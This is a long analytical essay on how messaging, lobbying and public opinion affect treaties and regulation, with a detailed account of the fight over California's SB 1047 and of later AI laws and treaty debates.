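Public reaction to a treaty can depend on who signs it. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), Mattes and Weeks used a series of survey experiments to test the old saying that only Nixon could go to China, meaning that a president known for toughness can make peace with less trouble at home. They describe the main experiment in *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban* (Good Authority, 2020).

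In spring 2017, 1,200 American adults read about an imaginary president in a 2027 dispute with China over the Arctic. The text described the president as either a hawk or a dove and, independently, as a Democrat or a Republican. In half the versions the president withdrew troops and cancelled military exercises, and in the other half nothing changed. Withdrawal raised disapproval of a dove by 35.4 points and of a hawk by 12. When people then read that China had responded with friendship, they rewarded the hawk but still penalised the dove.

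Mattes and Weeks found two reasons for the gap. When a hawk made the offer, people were more confident that it served the national interest and more likely to see the president as a moderate. In a follow-up study of 1,455 people in 2019, Americans disapproved more of reconciliation when the foreign leader was a hawk, because they expected that leader's country to break its promises. Opponents of an arms treaty can therefore benefit from describing the president as naive and the rival as aggressive, whatever the treaty contains. The Committee on the Present Danger constantly described the rival as aggressive.

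These penalties apply when everyone has just read about the president's policy. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium*, cite a Pew survey from December 2010 in which 52% of Americans had heard only a little about New START and 31% had heard nothing. For this reason, they leave voters out of their analysis and study how a president's reputation affects senators. Their results come from a mathematical model, which they compare with the history of four treaties, not from an experiment.

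In the model, politicians want both power abroad and money to spend at home. If a country spends a share *m* of its resources on its military and its rival spends *f*, a politician's satisfaction is

(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *f*)

where *g* is higher for hawks. If the rival spends 10%, a politician with a *g* of 0.9 would ideally spend 20%, and one with a *g* of 0.4 would spend 10%. So if the country now spends 20%, the second politician wants to cut the budget in half whether or not the rival cuts anything. A senator who sees this politician, as president, sign an arms treaty learns very little about whether the rival can be trusted. A hawk's signature is more informative, because a hawk would only agree to cuts that looked safe.

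Kreps and colleagues see the side-payments that Carter and Obama offered as a way to win an endorsement from a hawkish senator who knows the subject. Other senators can still learn from that endorsement, because the senator would demand more to endorse an unsafe treaty than a safe one, and the others can see what the president gave. In this account, a campaign can do a lot of damage by discouraging the few senators whose endorsement would reassure the rest, or by leading them to demand more for it.

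Their list of major American arms treaties with the Soviet Union and Russia weakly fits the expected pattern. The Senate eventually approved all nine that Republican presidents signed and four of the six that Democrats signed. With so few treaties, this difference is not statistically significant. Two of the Republican treaties, which limited underground nuclear explosions, were signed in 1974 and 1976 but not approved until 1990.

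### Replies, warnings and the passage of time

Most message experiments test one side's argument, but *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, tested what happens when people hear both. One topic was a proposal to limit a city's growth. Supporters argued that it would preserve open space, and opponents that it would raise housing costs. Each argument moved opinion when people heard it alone, but the effects largely cancelled out when they heard both. Weak arguments had little effect even on their own, and sometimes backfired when people also heard a strong opposing one. This suggests that a treaty's supporters can undo much of an opposing campaign's effect with a good counterargument, if it reaches the same people.

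People often hear the two sides weeks apart. Chong and Druckman's *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010) studied the effect of this gap through experiments on urban growth and the Patriot Act, the surveillance law that Congress passed after the September 2001 attacks. Most participants gave more weight to whichever argument they had heard last, because the effect of the earlier one had worn off. But people who had thought carefully about the first argument tended to stick with it. The Journalist's Resource concludes that campaigns should communicate early to shape first impressions, often to compete with rival messages, and late because the effects fade.

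That pattern favours whichever side can afford to advertise in the final weeks, but only where the public decides on a fixed date. The Senate has no fixed date for voting on a treaty, so by the time it votes, voters may have forgotten a burst of advertising from the previous year. The advertising may still have persuaded some senators to commit to a position while it was fresh.

The 1998 plan by opponents of Kyoto relied instead on getting dissenting scientists into the news. Jon Krosnick, whose surveys covered the 1997 debate, later tested this method with colleagues, as they describe in Boston Review. In a national survey, some people watched a television news story featuring a mainstream climate scientist. Others watched the same story plus a one-minute interview with a sceptical scientist. The added interview substantially reduced the share who thought that most scientists agreed that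 warming was happening. It also reduced the share who wanted the government to act and the share who favoured cap and trade, the approach of the Waxman–Markey bill.

The experiment supports the planners' assumption that sceptics on television could weaken support for climate policy. However, Boston Review gives no sample sizes or exact effects. Viewers also answered soon after watching, so the experiment didn't measure how much opinion would change over a year of such coverage.

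Sander van der Linden and three colleagues tested whether a warning could protect people from this kind of message. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017), they asked 2,167 Americans what percentage of climate scientists agreed that people were causing global warming, before and after showing them different combinations of messages:

- Reading that 97% of climate scientists agreed raised people's estimates by about 20 points.
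- Reading about a petition, supposedly signed by more than 31,000 scientists who disagreed, lowered them by about nine.
- Reading both left the average almost unchanged.
- Adding a general warning that some groups try to mislead the public about the science preserved about six of the 20 points.
- Adding specific criticism of the petition, such as the fact that its signatories included a member of the Spice Girls, preserved about 13.

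A warning therefore restored between a third and two thirds of what the petition had undone. The comparison with vaccination, which gives the method its name, is slightly overstated because the warning and the petition came minutes apart. Participants estimated how much scientists agree, which is different from supporting a law. A government could use the same technique against honest critics by warning people to expect propaganda.

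Many of the messages used by supporters of climate policy failed too. In other experiments that Krosnick and colleagues describe in Boston Review, support for a carbon tax increased when people were told that the government would return the money equally to all Americans, but not when they were told that it would pay for environmental protection or help for the needy. Support for cap and trade rose when people heard that a similar programme had already worked under the Clean Air Act, but not when they heard that cap and trade was efficient or that officials could enforce it.

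### Messages about AI

In the AI experiments, messages produced large changes in what people believed about the technology and much smaller ones in what they wanted the government to do about it. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) studied 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI could save energy, mainly in buildings. Others read that training and running AI systems consumed large amounts of electricity, and a control group read nothing. The texts attributed the information to either a scientist or a journalist.

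People then rated AI's effect on the environment, and their own support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, on scales from −100 to 100:

| | Control group's average | Change after positive message | Change after negative message |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | 41.7 | −4.2 | +5.4 |
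| Support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling | not given | +15.4 | −6.3 |

The decrease in support for regulation after the positive message, reported in the abstract as a finding, was not statistically significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.069), even with the more lenient one-sided test. The increase after the negative message was significant (*p* = 0.027). Both effects were small on a 200-point scale, and the average after the positive message was still about 37, well on the side of regulation. It made almost no difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the news.

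The positive message was better at winning support for subsidies than at reducing support for rules. Brodeur and colleagues suggest this was because the message and the subsidy were both about energy use in buildings. Good news about its products may therefore help an industry more when it wants public money than when it wants to avoid regulation. The study doesn't cover laws on the safety of AI models, and people may react differently to a warning about disasters than to one about electricity bills.

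The argument that America is in a race with China is more relevant to those laws. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report on a survey of 2,000 Americans, tested three short news articles. One quoted a national security official who wanted the United States to invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk warning that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning and quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. All respondents then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China.

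Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The official's article about staying ahead of China did not noticeably increase agreement, but the design may have hidden an effect of this crisis framing. Before the experiment began, everyone, including the control group, read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning, so the article could only add to a message the control group had already received. It is also unclear why Musk's warning worked and Hawking's did not, since both articles said that an arms race could cause a catastrophic war.

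Many people saw no conflict between the two policies. Of those who wanted cooperation, 29% also wanted more military investment, and answers to the two questions were almost unrelated. GovAI suggests that critics of an arms race need to explain that investing in military AI makes cooperation less likely. The survey was conducted when few Americans had used a chatbot, so people's views may now be harder to change.

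The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that opposes federal pre-emption of state AI laws, has more recent evidence on how voters react to such arguments. In Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, almost 6,200 Americans read quotations from well-known people without their names:

| Speaker and argument | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
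| Pope Leo XIV: builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% | not given |
| Senator Josh Hawley: AI works against the working man | 44% | not given |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI: AI will speed up scientific progress | 38% | 18% |
| David Sacks, White House adviser: cut red tape to help American companies win | 35% | 21% |
| Marc Andreessen, investor: developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% | 31% |

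These figures measure agreement, not persuasion, because no group answered the same questions without reading the quotations. The institute also chose which words would represent each person. Few people would object to moral discernment, and the pope's sentence did not ask them to accept any particular law. Sacks's statement is the closest to the race argument. More people agreed with it than disagreed, and 44% did neither, which leaves many people a campaign could try to persuade.

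The same survey included an experiment. Researchers told each person one position held by a Democratic or Republican candidate in their district, choosing the party and position at random, and asked whether it would make them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Supporting liability for AI companies for harm to children helped candidates of both parties, while supporting limits on state regulation of AI tended to hurt them. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about these limits, but those in Michigan and Louisiana strongly disliked them.

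Toscano and Stone call these genuine causal estimates, but advise readers to be skeptical of what people say about changing their vote. Random assignment allows a fair comparison between positions, but the hypothetical vote is still unrealistic because the question isolates a single issue. That issue may hardly matter to a voter who also knows the candidates' views on prices, immigration and abortion.

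Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, studied the content of laws rather than the arguments about them. In December 2025, they ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. In a conjoint experiment, people repeatedly choose between two invented proposals whose features vary at random. Researchers can estimate how much a feature matters by counting how often people pick proposals that have it.

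People preferred proposals that put safety first to those that put innovation first by 12 points, about 56% to 44%. They also preferred government regulation to self-regulation by companies, and international rules to national ones, but those gaps were about a quarter as large. Left-right ideology made no difference to these choices. American respondents preferred safety but had no clear preference between national and international rules, so supporters of an AI treaty could not count on Americans to favor it for being international.

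The proposals had no sponsor, party or opponents, so the results reflect people's preferences before any campaign. They suggest that opponents of a safety bill would do better to attack its costs or its chances of working than to attack its aim.

### Two ballot measures

Voters sometimes decide on a regulation directly in a ballot measure, after hearing from both sides for months. Unlike survey experiments, ballot measures involve real advertising, competing messages and a vote that counts, but they have no control group.

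In November 2012 Californians voted on Proposition 37, which would have required labels on many genetically modified foods. Opponents, including the seed company Monsanto and large food manufacturers, spent about $46 million, around five times as much as supporters. They argued in advertisements that the measure had arbitrary exemptions, such as restaurant meals, and would lead to lawsuits and raise a family's grocery bill by up to $400 a year. The $400 figure came from a study the opponents had paid for. They seldom attacked the idea that shoppers should know what they were buying.

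Six years later Washington State voted on Initiative 1631, a fee on carbon emissions that would have started at $15 a ton and paid mainly for clean energy and other environmental projects. Oil companies provided most of the roughly $31 million spent against it, a state record and about twice what supporters spent. Opponents again focused on the measure's details, saying it exempted some large polluters and gave voters little control over how officials would spend the money.

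| | Yes | No | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, September 2012 (USC/Los Angeles Times poll) | 61% | 25% | 14% |
| California, October 2012 (same pollster) | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| California, result | 48.6% | 51.4% | – |
| Washington, October 2018 (Crosscut/Elway poll) | 50% | 36% | 14% |
| Washington, result | 43.4% | 56.6% | – |

Support for Proposition 37 fell by 17 points in about a month, while opponents were advertising heavily on television. If nobody who had decided by October later changed their mind, about two thirds of the undecided voters chose no. In Washington, the undecided voters could not have produced the final result even if they had all voted no. Unless the poll was wrong, some people who told the pollster they were for the fee must have voted against it or stayed at home.

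The advertising can't be credited with the whole decline, because initiatives often start with a large lead and lose much of it by election day, including many that face no such spending. A pollster's short description emphasises an initiative's aim, and voters learn about its cost and details later. Voters who are still unsure often vote no to keep things as they are. Only about four in ten of the initiatives on state ballots since 1904 have passed.

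In 2016 Washington voters rejected an earlier carbon tax, Initiative 732, with 40.7% in favour. Its opponents spent a small fraction of what the oil companies spent two years later, yet it did slightly worse than the 2018 measure. Some environmental groups had refused to back it, which may have cost it votes that the 2018 measure won. The comparison still makes it hard to argue that the $31 million turned a popular policy into an unpopular one.

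The two results also differ from what Krosnick's experiments would predict. The 2016 tax was designed to return its revenue through cuts in other taxes, while the 2018 fee was designed to fund environmental spending. People in the experiments had liked giving the money back and had been unmoved by environmental spending, but the 2018 fee got more votes. Tax cuts are less visible than equal payments to everyone, so this is not an exact test. Still, it shows how a message that works in a survey can be outweighed by the other reasons people have for voting.

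### Evidence from field experiments

Field experiments can use random assignment in real elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, covers 40 existing field experiments and nine new ones that they ran. They found that canvassers, phone calls and mail had, on average, about zero effect on which candidate people chose in American general elections. Contact months before the election sometimes changed minds at first, but the effect disappeared by election day.

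Kalla and Broockman's finding suggests that the survey experiments overstate the effects of campaign messages, and it fits Chong and Druckman's finding that effects decay. But it applies less well to treaties and ballot measures. Most voters in a general election know which party they prefer, so a leaflet is unlikely to change their choice. Kalla and Broockman note that campaigns can persuade more voters in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't choose by party label. They also had few experiments on television advertising, the main expense in California and Washington.

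Todd Rogers and Joel Middleton tested a ballot campaign in Oregon in 2008. A political group mailed voters a guide with its recommendations on that year's initiatives, and the researchers randomly chose which precincts received it. Official precinct results showed that the guide moved votes for some initiatives and against others, without changing how many people voted. The researchers estimated that two of the initiatives would have passed if the group had not campaigned against them. The guide cost far less than a television campaign. It also gave people a recommendation as they filled in their ballots, which Oregonians do at home. That timing favours the campaigner, so a commercial seen weeks earlier may not have the same effect.

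### What a three-point shift can do

Real campaigns seem to shift opinion by a few percentage points more often than by the 17 or 19 points found in the nuclear treaty experiment. Whether a shift of a few points matters depends on a measure's initial level of support.

If a campaign persuades three in every hundred voters to switch from yes to no, a measure with 70% support still wins easily with 67%, but one with 51% support falls to 48% and loses. The second measure would still lose, by 48 votes to 49, if those three voters left the question blank instead.

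Proposition 37 lost by 2.8 points, so it would have passed if 1.4% of voters had switched from no to yes. If support for a similar measure without a rich opponent would have fallen from 61% to 53%, the campaign accounts for only about four points of the 12-point drop in support for Proposition 37, but those four points decided the result. Initiative 1631 lost by 13.2 points, so the campaign against it would have had to switch 6.6% of voters from yes to no to cause the defeat. That is possible but harder to believe given what happened in 2016.

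Because senators vote on treaties, the effect of a shift in public opinion depends partly on the level of support in each state. Jeong estimates that New START had at least 57% support in every state, so a three-point loss everywhere would still have left a majority in favor in each, and no senator could have cited the shift as a reason to vote no. If support in ten states had been 51%, the same loss would have given up to 20 senators a majority of voters to cite.

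### Messages to legislators

The same experimental method can test campaigns aimed at lawmakers. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislators about AI policy in 2021, and reported the results in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023). Some emails told a story, some offered expert information, and others were more neutral. Some also presented AI as an ethical matter, and others as a matter of economic and technological competition.

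Stories and expert information both increased legislators' engagement, such as clicking on links in the email, by about 30% or more compared with the neutral message. Stories worked at least as well as expert information, which is surprising for such a technical subject. Campaigners on either side may therefore get as much attention from state legislators with an anecdote as with a policy report. Legislators responded about equally to messages about ethics and messages about competition.

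However, Schiff and Schiff could not see whether a legislator or an aide had clicked, and a lawmaker who follows a link about AI may later support regulation, oppose it or forget about it. Their emails also introduced a topic that few state legislatures had yet debated. If a legislator were facing a vote on a particular AI bill, an extra email would compete with messages from companies, party leaders and constituents.

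## Campaigns against AI safety bills and AI treaties

In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence. Both houses of the state legislature passed it by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Both sides published their letters, so we can check their public claims against the bill's text.

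### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to AI models trained using more than 10^26 mathematical operations and more than $100 million of computing power. It also applied to models made by fine-tuning, or further training, one of these models with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing over $10 million.

Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that included tests. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The main examples were mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such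 harm remained. The developer also had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. If a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million.

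### Letters, a website and lobbyists

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, led the public campaign against the bill. The state Senate had already passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May (Fortune, 2024), so the two firms concentrated on the Assembly. In June, Andreessen Horowitz published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, a question-and-answer page in which Midha (2024), a partner at the firm, advised Californians to read the bill, phone their Assembly member and post on Twitter.

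The firm also launched a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for voters to send. The site claimed that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Y Combinator organised a letter that more than 140 companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*.

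The largest companies mostly kept a lower profile. According to Transformer, an Assembly committee's analysis listed IBM as opposed, Google as opposed unless the bill changed, and Meta as having concerns. Transformer also reported that Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were either lobbying against the bill or belonged to trade associations that were, though members don't always share an association's position.

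One of those associations, Chamber of Progress, published a list of the bill's opponents titled *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. The list includes a quotation calling the bill a play for "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies wanted rules that would keep out smaller rivals. But in mid-August The Nation (2024) found that none of the major AI companies supported the bill. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which presented themselves as defenders of small firms, both owned stakes in OpenAI.

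Lobbyists also tried to influence Governor Newsom. The journalist Garrison Lovely reports in *Lies and deception* that Andreessen Horowitz hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist and encouraged senior politicians to criticise the bill. Lovely is a harsh critic of the firm, and the hiring alone does not show what the adviser told Newsom or whether it changed his mind.

### Whether developers risked prison

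Y Combinator's letter claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". At the time, the bill required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, what critical harms a model might cause and how far their safety protocol might fail to prevent them. Perjury in California means stating as true something one knows is false. Wiener (2024) pointed out in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that honest mistakes and wrong predictions are not perjury.

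Midha's page contained both a fairly accurate version of the claim and a misleading one. Its introduction said a developer could go to jail for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new state agency. Later, in an answer about what happens when other people misuse a model, Midha said no rational founder would "risk jail time or financial ruin".

In August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent Wiener a reasonable objection to the certificate, different from and more careful than what Y Combinator had told legislators. The firm conceded that perjury requires wilful conduct, but said that officers would have to swear to vague judgements about risk and might face prosecution for leaving out a remote disaster. It argued that their lawyers would tell them to list every danger they could think of, which would make the certificates less informative.

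The legislature then removed the perjury clause in August. The final text required a senior officer to sign a statement of compliance, and its enforcement section provided only for civil lawsuits. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) argues that the change probably made little difference, because prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and juries rarely convict. The prison claim was therefore false about honest mistakes, and true of deliberate lies only until August.

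Wiener also described the bill inaccurately. He wrote in July that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. According to Brookings, the bill at that stage also allowed lawsuits over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred.

### The case against the bill

The most serious objection concerned open models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and modify them. Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman and the senior Democrat on the House science committee, raised it in a letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Small companies use advanced open models that they could never afford to train. Lofgren wrote that if the original developer is liable for what strangers do with a model, it will naturally stop publishing. She cited a federal report from July 2024 that recommended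 monitoring open models but not restricting them for the time being.

Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, argued that the shutdown requirement would end open models, because a developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. Wiener replied that the requirement covered only models still under the developer's control. Brookings found the wording ambiguous at the time, and the legislature corrected it in August.

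The correction did not remove the risk of liability. People could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might decide that a developer had been careless to publish a dangerous model. The bill would probably have discouraged companies from openly releasing their most dangerous models, which its supporters could count as a benefit. Lofgren answered that there was little evidence of such danger, while discrimination and misinformation were already doing harm.

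Supporters and opponents also disagreed about whether the liability was new. Brookings noted that negligence law already required AI developers to take reasonable care. Andreessen Horowitz replied that contracts between developers and users block many negligence claims over purely financial losses. Both points are sound. Although the standard of care already existed, the audits, reports and the attorney general's power to seek a share of training costs were new.

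The claims about start-ups were weaker. Andreessen Horowitz said even young AI companies routinely had training costs above $100 million, but its evidence was that many had raised more than that from investors, and the threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model. The firm also said at least three existing models exceeded the limit of 3 × 10^25 operations, but that limit was for fine-tuning, and the firm was counting all the computing used to train those models from the start.

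Its argument about growth was better. It cited an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a company whose largest model used 3 × 10^25 operations would pass 10^26 in about ten months. However, a model also had to cost over $100 million to be covered. Wiener had added that condition so that cheaper computing would not bring small companies under the law.

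The firm's claim that anyone who modified a covered model would fall under the law was wrong, because the duties applied only to those who used enough computing power to count as developers. But the complaint about fine-tuning had more basis than Brookings acknowledges, because Wiener's July letter described a fine-tuning test based only on computing power, and the $10 million minimum seems to have come later.

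Andreessen Horowitz also made two conflicting legal arguments. It said the bill unlawfully regulated business outside California, and that developers could escape it by leaving the state. Wiener said the bill covered any developer doing business in California, but the bill's final definition of a developer does not mention the state, so the firm had a fair point about the drafting.

Lofgren wrote that the bill was premature because the science of testing AI models was in its infancy, and nobody yet had standard tests to show whether a model could cause a critical harm. She also said the bill would force companies to follow federal guidance that did not exist. *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply from the bill's supporters to House Democrats who repeated this claim, answered that federal guidance had come out in July and that companies did not have to follow it. The final text told them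 only to "consider" it. The reply corrected a mistake about the bill but did not address the concern that the available tests were unreliable.

### Amendments and the veto

The legislature made several concessions in August. It replaced a proposed regulatory division with a nine-member board, and a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care. Critics at Caltech had called the "reasonable assurance" standard virtually impossible to meet, although the bill said it did not mean full certainty. Brookings thinks this misreading probably contributed to the change.

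Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked for the most important amendment to SB 1047. According to Brookings, the amendment allowed the attorney general to sue only after a critical harm had occurred or become imminent. The final text limits the largest penalties this way, but it appears to let the attorney general seek a court order over other violations. After the amendment, Anthropic said that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. *In Support of SB 1047*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, lists Elon Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the bill's supporters.

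The Assembly passed the bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended version by 30 to 9 the next day, according to an encyclopedia article, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Senate vote in May had been 32 to 1. Overriding a veto would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed it to the end, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it applied whether or not a model was used in a risky setting. He did not mention prison, China or open models.

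Newsom's first objection, that the bill left out small models, was nearly the opposite of Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator's complaint that it would burden small developers. He also rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. The veto does match the opponents' preference for regulating uses instead of models, which Midha had urged in June. The campaign may therefore have influenced him, but his message is poor evidence that its most dramatic claims did. He may also have had reasons he did not publish, including the wishes of the AI industry in California, which he described as home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

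### The laws that followed

Newsom said he would work with Li and others on a replacement. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) suggested that supporters of safety laws could learn from the defeat and tailor their next attempts. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not require outside audits or a shutdown capability, and it limits penalties to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

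New York's RAISE Act became weaker between passage and signature. The version legislators passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the signed law while asking for a national standard. Industry-funded super PACs later opposed the act's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, when he ran for Congress.

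Illinois has since passed its own law, SB 315. These laws show that opposition from investors and large companies does not always stop state regulation. But in California and New York, the companies could accept the laws partly because governors and legislators had removed the provisions the companies disliked most. Someone who counted only bills passed and defeated would miss this effect of lobbying.

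### Federal pre-emption

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters said that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. OpenAI had asked the White House for federal pre-emption that March. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly opposed the ban, as did a group of 40 state attorneys general and many Republican governors.

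Senators tried to save the ban by tying it to federal broadband money, and then by negotiating a five-year version. When that deal collapsed, the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban from the bill. Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor in the Senate, voted to remove it once he knew he had lost, so the vote overstates the opposition. Like the 95 senators who voted for the Byrd–Hagel resolution, the 99 had different aims.

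Supporters of pre-emption tried again in the autumn, this time through the annual defence bill, and failed. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration considered burdensome. It also called for a federal law to override conflicting state rules. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit or lost funding may discourage a legislature from passing one.

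Federal agencies also ask for written comments on AI policy. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, and universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The researchers found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone by supplying most of the technical information. Their data exclude private meetings. They also removed mass-comment campaigns and attachments shorter than two pages, so the study cannot measure the effect of form letters.

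### Lobbying over the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which took effect in stages from 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Companies lobbied to keep general-purpose models out of that category. In June 2023 Time reported, citing documents it had obtained, that OpenAI had told EU officials its general-purpose systems were not high-risk in themselves. At the time, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for AI regulation. A company can consistently support some rules and oppose others, but Altman's speeches gave the public an incomplete picture of what OpenAI wanted.

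That month more than 150 executives, many from European manufacturers, signed an open letter warning that the draft law would endanger Europe's competitiveness. In November France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The French start-up Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha had lobbied for lighter treatment. The final law still has binding duties for general-purpose models, and further duties for those trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold.

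In July 2025, after the EU AI Act had become law, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in applying it. The European Commission proposed a delay that November, and the EU adopted one in 2026. The main duties for high-risk AI moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

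The companies got most of the time they had asked for, but their letter may not have been decisive. The technical standards setting out how to comply were late, and officials would have had trouble enforcing the duties without them. Industry experts help write those standards, so critics can suspect companies of delaying them, but the delay alone does not show that anyone caused it on purpose.

### Arguments over AI treaties

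No treaty limiting advanced AI has yet come before the US Senate, so opponents have had no vote to win. The debate is still mostly between specialists. Two articles from the summer of 2026 give opposite advice.

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) was written for the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank sceptical of arms control. Dodge and Hochberg argue that China wants an agreement because it expects to cheat, while American courts would make American companies comply. As precedents for cheating, they cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. They also argue that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so slowing everyone down would help it catch up.

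Dodge and Hochberg's argument about verification is more specific to AI. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and nothing visible distinguishes the two uses. They conclude that the United States should deny China chips, software and cloud computing without waiting for its agreement. They say that Claude largely wrote the section containing the verification argument, based on a conversation one of them had with it, and that they edited the text.

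Their alternative, denying China advanced chips, faces part of the same problem because the United States has to know where the chips go and who rents them. The article describes smuggling and cloud rentals that evade the current controls. If governments could track chips well enough to enforce export controls, they could use some of the same information to check compliance with a treaty. They would also need to know what the chips are computing, which ownership records do not show.

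The opposing article, *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, appeared in the Arms Control Association's journal, though Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) work with the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. They want restraint to begin before armed forces depend on a technology. They describe an April 2026 conference of more than 100 experts in Pacific Grove, California. Its organisers published seven principles on AI in nuclear and biological security, including that people must keep meaningful control over the use of nuclear weapons.

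Shaw and colleagues agree that AI fits poorly with treaties that count and limit weapons. They propose that AI companies, governments and weapons experts agree on standards before companies release new capabilities. A country could keep its own nuclear decisions under human control even if China did not, so the cheating argument is weaker against that principle than against limits that would require a country to give up a military advantage. The principles also have no means of enforcement, and Shaw and colleagues concede that many firms and investors do not yet see nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility.

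### The methods compared

The table uses the same list of methods for both sides. "Documented" means letters, websites, official texts or direct reporting show that the side used the method, "alleged" means critics claim the side used it but lack adequate proof, and "absent" means the public record of these disputes contains no clear example.

| Method | Earlier case | Opponents of AI rules | Campaigners for AI rules |
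|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about a rival power | Soviet strength, in the SALT II debate | Documented | Absent in the case for SB 1047 |
| Doubts about verification | SALT II and the test ban | Documented for treaties | Documented, as a difficulty they concede |
| Expert dissent | Team B and the Kyoto sceptics | Documented | Documented |
| Cost to small firms | Burden of chemical weapons inspections on companies | Documented | Documented in reverse, as a promise to exempt them |
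| Coalition fronts | The Global Climate Information Project | Open coalitions documented; a hidden sponsor absent for SB 1047 | Alleged |
| Delay in favour of a better measure | Rowny's preference for a tougher SALT treaty | Documented | Absent |

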